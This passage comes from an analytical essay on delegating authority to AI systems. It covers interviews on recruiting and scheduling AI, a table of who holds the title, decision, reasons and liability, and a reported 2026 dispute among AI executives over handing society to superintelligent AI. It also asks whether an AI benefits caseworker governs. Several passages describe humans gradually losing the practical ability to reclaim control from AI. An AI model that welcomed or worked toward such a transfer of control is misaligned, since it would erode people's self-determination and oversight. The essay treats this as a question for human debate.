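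The managerial systems had a subtler effect. A recruiting director could still reject the AI's recommendation, but he said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". If everyone in the firm prefers to avoid defending a disagreement with the AI, it will choose most of the staff without anyone having given it the authority to do so.

Other workers ignored the AI. At a multinational chain, staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came in to check on them, then went back to their own arrangements. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignore such a system disrupt everyone else's work. Raz might say this gives workers a reason to obey, since they would coordinate better by following the schedule than by improvising. But he also thinks people must be able to find out whether an authority deserves obedience, and one of the chain's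 workers couldn't even find out why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The examples of each role also came mostly from one line of work, so the bank employees' difficulties may have as much to do with lending as with the AI's position. Nobody interviewed the customers, who might not care whether the employee they dealt with made the decision.

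The following table sets out who held each part of the post. Some of the entries on liability are inferences from ordinary company law.

| Case | Has the title | Makes the decision | Gives reasons | Is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah acne pilot, from stage two | A doctor | The AI | Clinicians at the company | The company and its doctors |
| VITAL | The AI | The partners, who promised to heed the AI | The partners | The fund and its human directors |
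| Albania's "minister" | The AI | On paper, the prime minister | The prime minister | The prime minister and the state |
| Loan software | A bank employee | The AI | The employee | The bank |

In each case, the AI has either the title or the decision, but it never has to explain itself or bear the consequences of its mistakes. Some regulators insist on this. Jain notes, for example, that India's securities regulator holds the firms it supervises "solely responsible" for the output of any AI they use. Nobody therefore had to settle whether the AI was a moral agent or mattered morally. The arrangements did require a human willing to take on the AI's missing responsibilities, and the bank employees seem never to have been asked whether they were willing.

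### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue in public about much larger transfers of power. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) and that in many cases it should. She cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

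She describes an argument by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Likewise, if an AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it would be irrational and perhaps unethical. Volokh's argument about judges is similar, but it relies on a panel of experts instead of accident figures.

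Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the New York Times, he said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when a decision was "life-critical". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if AI would decide better.

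Executives at rival companies had been taking the other side, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

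Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He argued that Axios had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he thinks more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save lives. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

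The two accounts conflict less than the exchange suggests. Mills reported what some employees believe, and Amodei denied believing it himself. The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, but at least one of them is consistent with his distinction, because driving a car is a life-critical task. Distributing an economy's resources is harder to describe as a task, though he had offered that only as one possibility.

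### Whether a caseworker governs

An AI benefits caseworker is a difficult case for Amodei's distinction. Deciding a claim looks like a task because it has a clear beginning and end, and someone can check the result. But it also looks like governing, because the man with the bad back didn't choose the AI and can't take his claim to a competitor, and its decision settles what the state owes him.

One could define governing as having normative power, the power to change people's duties. A self-driving car affects what happens to people but doesn't change their duties, whereas the AI caseworker can oblige a man to attend a medical assessment. Nolla's AI doesn't govern its patients by this standard, because they can choose not to use the cream. But a camera that issues speeding fines would count as governing, and few people would call that a threat to self-determination.

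A speed camera seems harmless because somebody else set the speed limit, but an AI caseworker handling benefit claims has to interpret phrases such as "unable to work". If it interprets that phrase harshly in 10,000 claims a year, its decisions together amount to a policy that no minister announced, even though each one may be only a task.

Amodei's post suggests a different standard, that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". An AI caseworker could meet this standard, at least in Britain, where parliament voted in 1998 to let computers make benefits decisions. But a parliament could also vote to let an AI set the level of benefits, or write the whole budget. Amodei could answer that a parliament has no right to give away some powers, since he lists self-determination separately from legitimacy. He would then have to say which powers those are, because the distinction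 between governing and completing tasks doesn't identify them.

Wang's rivals haven't specified how large a part of society must be for handing it over to AI to matter, either. Someone who opposes handing over society can still disagree with Wang about whether a benefits agency is large enough.

Voters would also need to be able to take the power back. Suppose an agency gives all its claims to an AI and lets its caseworkers go. Ten years later, a new government wants humans to decide claims again. It has the legal right to make that change, but nobody at the agency has handled a claim since the caseworkers left. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will lose their grasp of finance and politics in much this way, without any AI formally taking over. Something similar had already begun to happen at the recruiting director's firm, even though it had asked its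 AI only for a recommendation.
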